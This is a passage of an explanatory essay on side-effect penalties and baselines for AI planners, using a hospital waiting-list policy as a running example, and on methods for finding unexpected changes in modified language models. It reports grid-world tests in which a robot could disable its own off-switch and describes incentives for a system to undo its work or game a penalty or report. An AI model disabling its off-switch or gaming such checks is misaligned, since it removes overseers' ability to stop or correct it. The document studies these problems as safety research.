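If doing nothing scores 0, B remains the best choice until the weight λ reaches 28.8. A very rough choice of weight would be good enough here, but a smaller gap between the plan and doing nothing would leave less room for error. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the system does something useful.

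They tested AUP in five small grid worlds. In four, a robot had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, or stopping a pallet on its way to someone. In the fifth, it had to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back afterwards. The table compares full AUP with several alternatives.

| Method | Tests passed | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|
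| No penalty | 2 | Crate, person, off-switch |
| Penalty for situations that become harder to reach | 3 | Off-switch, vase |
| AUP compared with the starting situation | 3 | Off-switch, pallet |
| AUP compared with never having acted | 4 | Vase |
| AUP that penalises only losses of ability | 4 | Off-switch |
| Full AUP | 5 | None |

The other goals were random, and the software had no information about which side effects the researchers had in mind. In the crate test, as few as five random goals were enough. Turner and colleagues think this works because different abilities tend to rise and fall together. For example, a robot that wedges a crate into a corner makes many different tasks harder.

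AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses, because a robot that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. Applied to a policy, the same rule would flag a clause that gave the hospital new powers, such as deciding which doctors may refer patients.

The original method counts only the system's own abilities. Klassen and colleagues point out that a tall robot can put an object on a high shelf and still reach it later, while shorter people cannot. Likewise, refusing patients does not reduce the hospital's ability to treat anyone it chooses. The calculation has to include the patients' goals to reveal the harm, as the example above did.

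Language-model agents can use a similar penalty. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) found that a penalty based on ratings from weaker models reduced ethical violations in text adventure games.

### Choosing the baseline

All these methods depend on the baseline used for comparison. Today's situation is the simplest choice, but the hospital's list is already growing, so comparing a plan's results with today's list could attribute growth to the plan that it did not cause. In Turner's tests, the system that used the starting situation as its baseline stopped the pallet, which would have moved if the system had done nothing.

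Comparing with what would have happened if the system had never acted solves this, but gives the system an incentive to undo its own work. A robot that rescues a vase from a conveyor belt keeps being penalized, because the vase would otherwise have broken. It can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. A hospital planner with the same incentive could treat extra patients to meet this year's target, then cut clinics next year until the total number treated matched the baseline.

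Turner and colleagues removed this incentive by comparing each step with doing nothing from that point on. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a side effect this comparison can miss. Someone opens the front door to go shopping, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so closing the door brings no benefit in the calculation.

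The same thing can happen when a policy comes up for renewal. A second year of the stricter criteria means 20 more refusals a week than accepting every referral would, but no change from current practice.

Krakovna and colleagues prefer to compare with inaction from the beginning. Lindner and colleagues find neither option satisfactory, because a system should undo some effects, such as the open door, and leave others alone, such as the rescued vase. The difficulty is smaller for a report that people read, because staff can include both comparisons, and because the report alone gives the planner no reason to undo anything. The incentive returns if staff keep generating plans until one produces a short report.

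### When doing nothing is harmful

For a car already on a highway, doing nothing probably means a crash. The hospital's default is also bad, and a strong penalty for departing from it would favour letting the wait grow.

Krakovna and colleagues reply that the baseline represents what happens by default, which need not be safe or desirable. A bad default outcome is not a side effect, because the system did not cause it. They use the baseline to decide which future tasks the system should keep possible. In one of their tests, a system rewarded for preserving every possible future task took sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a person from eating it. When the reward covered only tasks that would have remained possible by default, the system left the sushi alone.

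This clarifies who caused what, but does not make the default a good plan. Lindner and colleagues argue that a penalty needs a baseline known to be safe, and that designing one for tasks such as driving remains an open problem. A policy report can handle this more simply by listing the effects of doing nothing in a separate column, as in the hospital's comparison above.

### Penalties for changes that people want

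A good policy has effects beyond its stated goal. If the evening clinics opened, patients would recover sooner, return to work and need fewer painkillers. A penalty based only on the size of a change would count all of these effects against the clinics.

Lindner and colleagues conclude that the measure of distance must take some account of which changes are good. Penalising all change makes sense if people have already arranged the world to suit themselves, as in a tidy house. It makes less sense for public policy, where people usually ask for a recommendation because they dislike the present arrangement.

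For this reason, the comparison seems more useful for policy as a source of questions than as an automatic penalty. A manager can approve a change such as "patients recover sooner" in a few seconds. The penalty is better suited to choosing between plans that achieve about the same thing, such as A and B above.

### Too many changes to read

Almost any plan changes thousands of small things. If the hospital moved its clinics to the evening, all of its 4,160 appointments a year might involve different people at different times. Lindner and colleagues discuss an extreme case, in which a small action eventually changes the weather. The system will do nothing if the penalty treats every difference as important, and lowering the penalty's weight enough to let the system act may make it too weak to prevent real harm.

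One remedy is to use less detailed facts, such as the average wait in each district instead of the date of every appointment. But these can hide harm, as the total of 2,480 untreated people did. A report could start with totals and let reviewers break them down by district, age or illness.

Reviewers could also use the methods above to sort the changes, first reading those that prevent someone from reaching a goal, or those that the best plans cannot avoid. A harm that scores low on both could still end up far down the list, so staff could read a random sample of the remaining entries to estimate how often this happens.

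### Facts missing from the model

Like a proof or a simulation, a comparison covers only what is in the world model. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise's *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* considers how this problem changes when software learns the model from data.

People who build a planning model by hand usually write the goal at the same time, so they know every fact in the model. Someone who sets a goal for a learned model may not know which facts the model contains or exactly what they mean, such as how small an object must be to count as "small". That person may also expect the software to fill gaps in the goal with common sense. Both problems make it easier to leave something out of the goal and overlook the resulting side effects.

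A learned model can also contain facts that nobody would have thought to include. If the hospital's software learned its model from all the region's health records, the model might cover emergency visits and prescriptions, even though the managers had asked only about waiting times. If the refused patients would need more painkillers, the comparison could show it. Klassen and colleagues therefore want researchers to develop models that cover more effects of an action than a particular task requires.

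They did not test this argument with an experiment. The worlds in their earlier tests were handmade and already included the relevant facts, such as which squares had oil on them. A learned model can also be wrong and may show a real side effect as impossible.

People can sometimes compensate for a fact the model lacks. Klassen and colleagues mention software that offers several different plans and lets the user choose. A nurse who sees three plans for the clinics might reject the one that would leave another ward short of staff, even if the model has no information about that ward. Klassen and colleagues also suggest watching for side effects while a plan is under way, which could reveal some that the model missed.

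### Searching for differences between language models

The best evidence here on open-ended search comes from comparing language models. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, looked for unexpected changes after someone had modified a model. Their method has three steps:

1. The original and modified models answer the same prompts, which the researchers group by topic.
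2. For each topic, another language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes how the two models differ.
3. A language model receives this description and some new answers, without knowing which model wrote them. If the description helps it tell the two apart reliably, the difference passes.

The third step guards against differences that appear only in the first batch of answers. The researchers also adjusted the statistical test for the number of descriptions, so only about 5 per cent of those that pass should be false.

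Researchers first gave a model one of 36 hidden personalities at a time and ran the search four times for each personality. They left out the topic written to test for that personality. Every search still produced at least one description that matched the hidden personality, and on average 65 per cent of the topics produced a match.

They then examined three real modifications, with 200 descriptions for each. The table shows how many passed, averaged over three runs.

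| Modification | Differences that passed |
|---|---|
| Training a model on another model's reasoning | 146 |
| Editing ten facts | 91 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 11 |

The most surprising changes were in the edited model. The researchers had changed only ten facts, one of which involved Albania's capital, but Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union began to appear in the model's answers on unrelated topics. Its answers also became more likely to justify harm or deception. A standard test that compared only how likely the models were to answer "yes" or "no" had shown almost no change. Removing knowledge of Harry Potter from a model had little effect on most topics but made it worse at completing factual sentences about other subjects.

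The search cost about 9 cents per description, or roughly $18 per modification. It can miss rare failures and any behavior the prompts don't elicit. A description can also pass when only part of it is true, because one correct detail may be enough to tell the models apart.

Pope and colleagues could query both models as often as they liked, but before a hospital adopts a plan, the world with the plan exists only in a simulation. None of the experiments described here tested an open-ended search on a public policy. The experiments on planning and penalties used small artificial worlds, and the two studies from 2026 tested language models.

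A hospital could still try the same procedure on simulated records. Staff would run the simulation many times with and without the plan, have a language model describe the differences in half of the runs, and test those descriptions on the other half. A difference that also appeared in the second half would be a regular feature of the simulation. Staff would then have to ask family doctors, nurses and patients whether they would expect it in real life.
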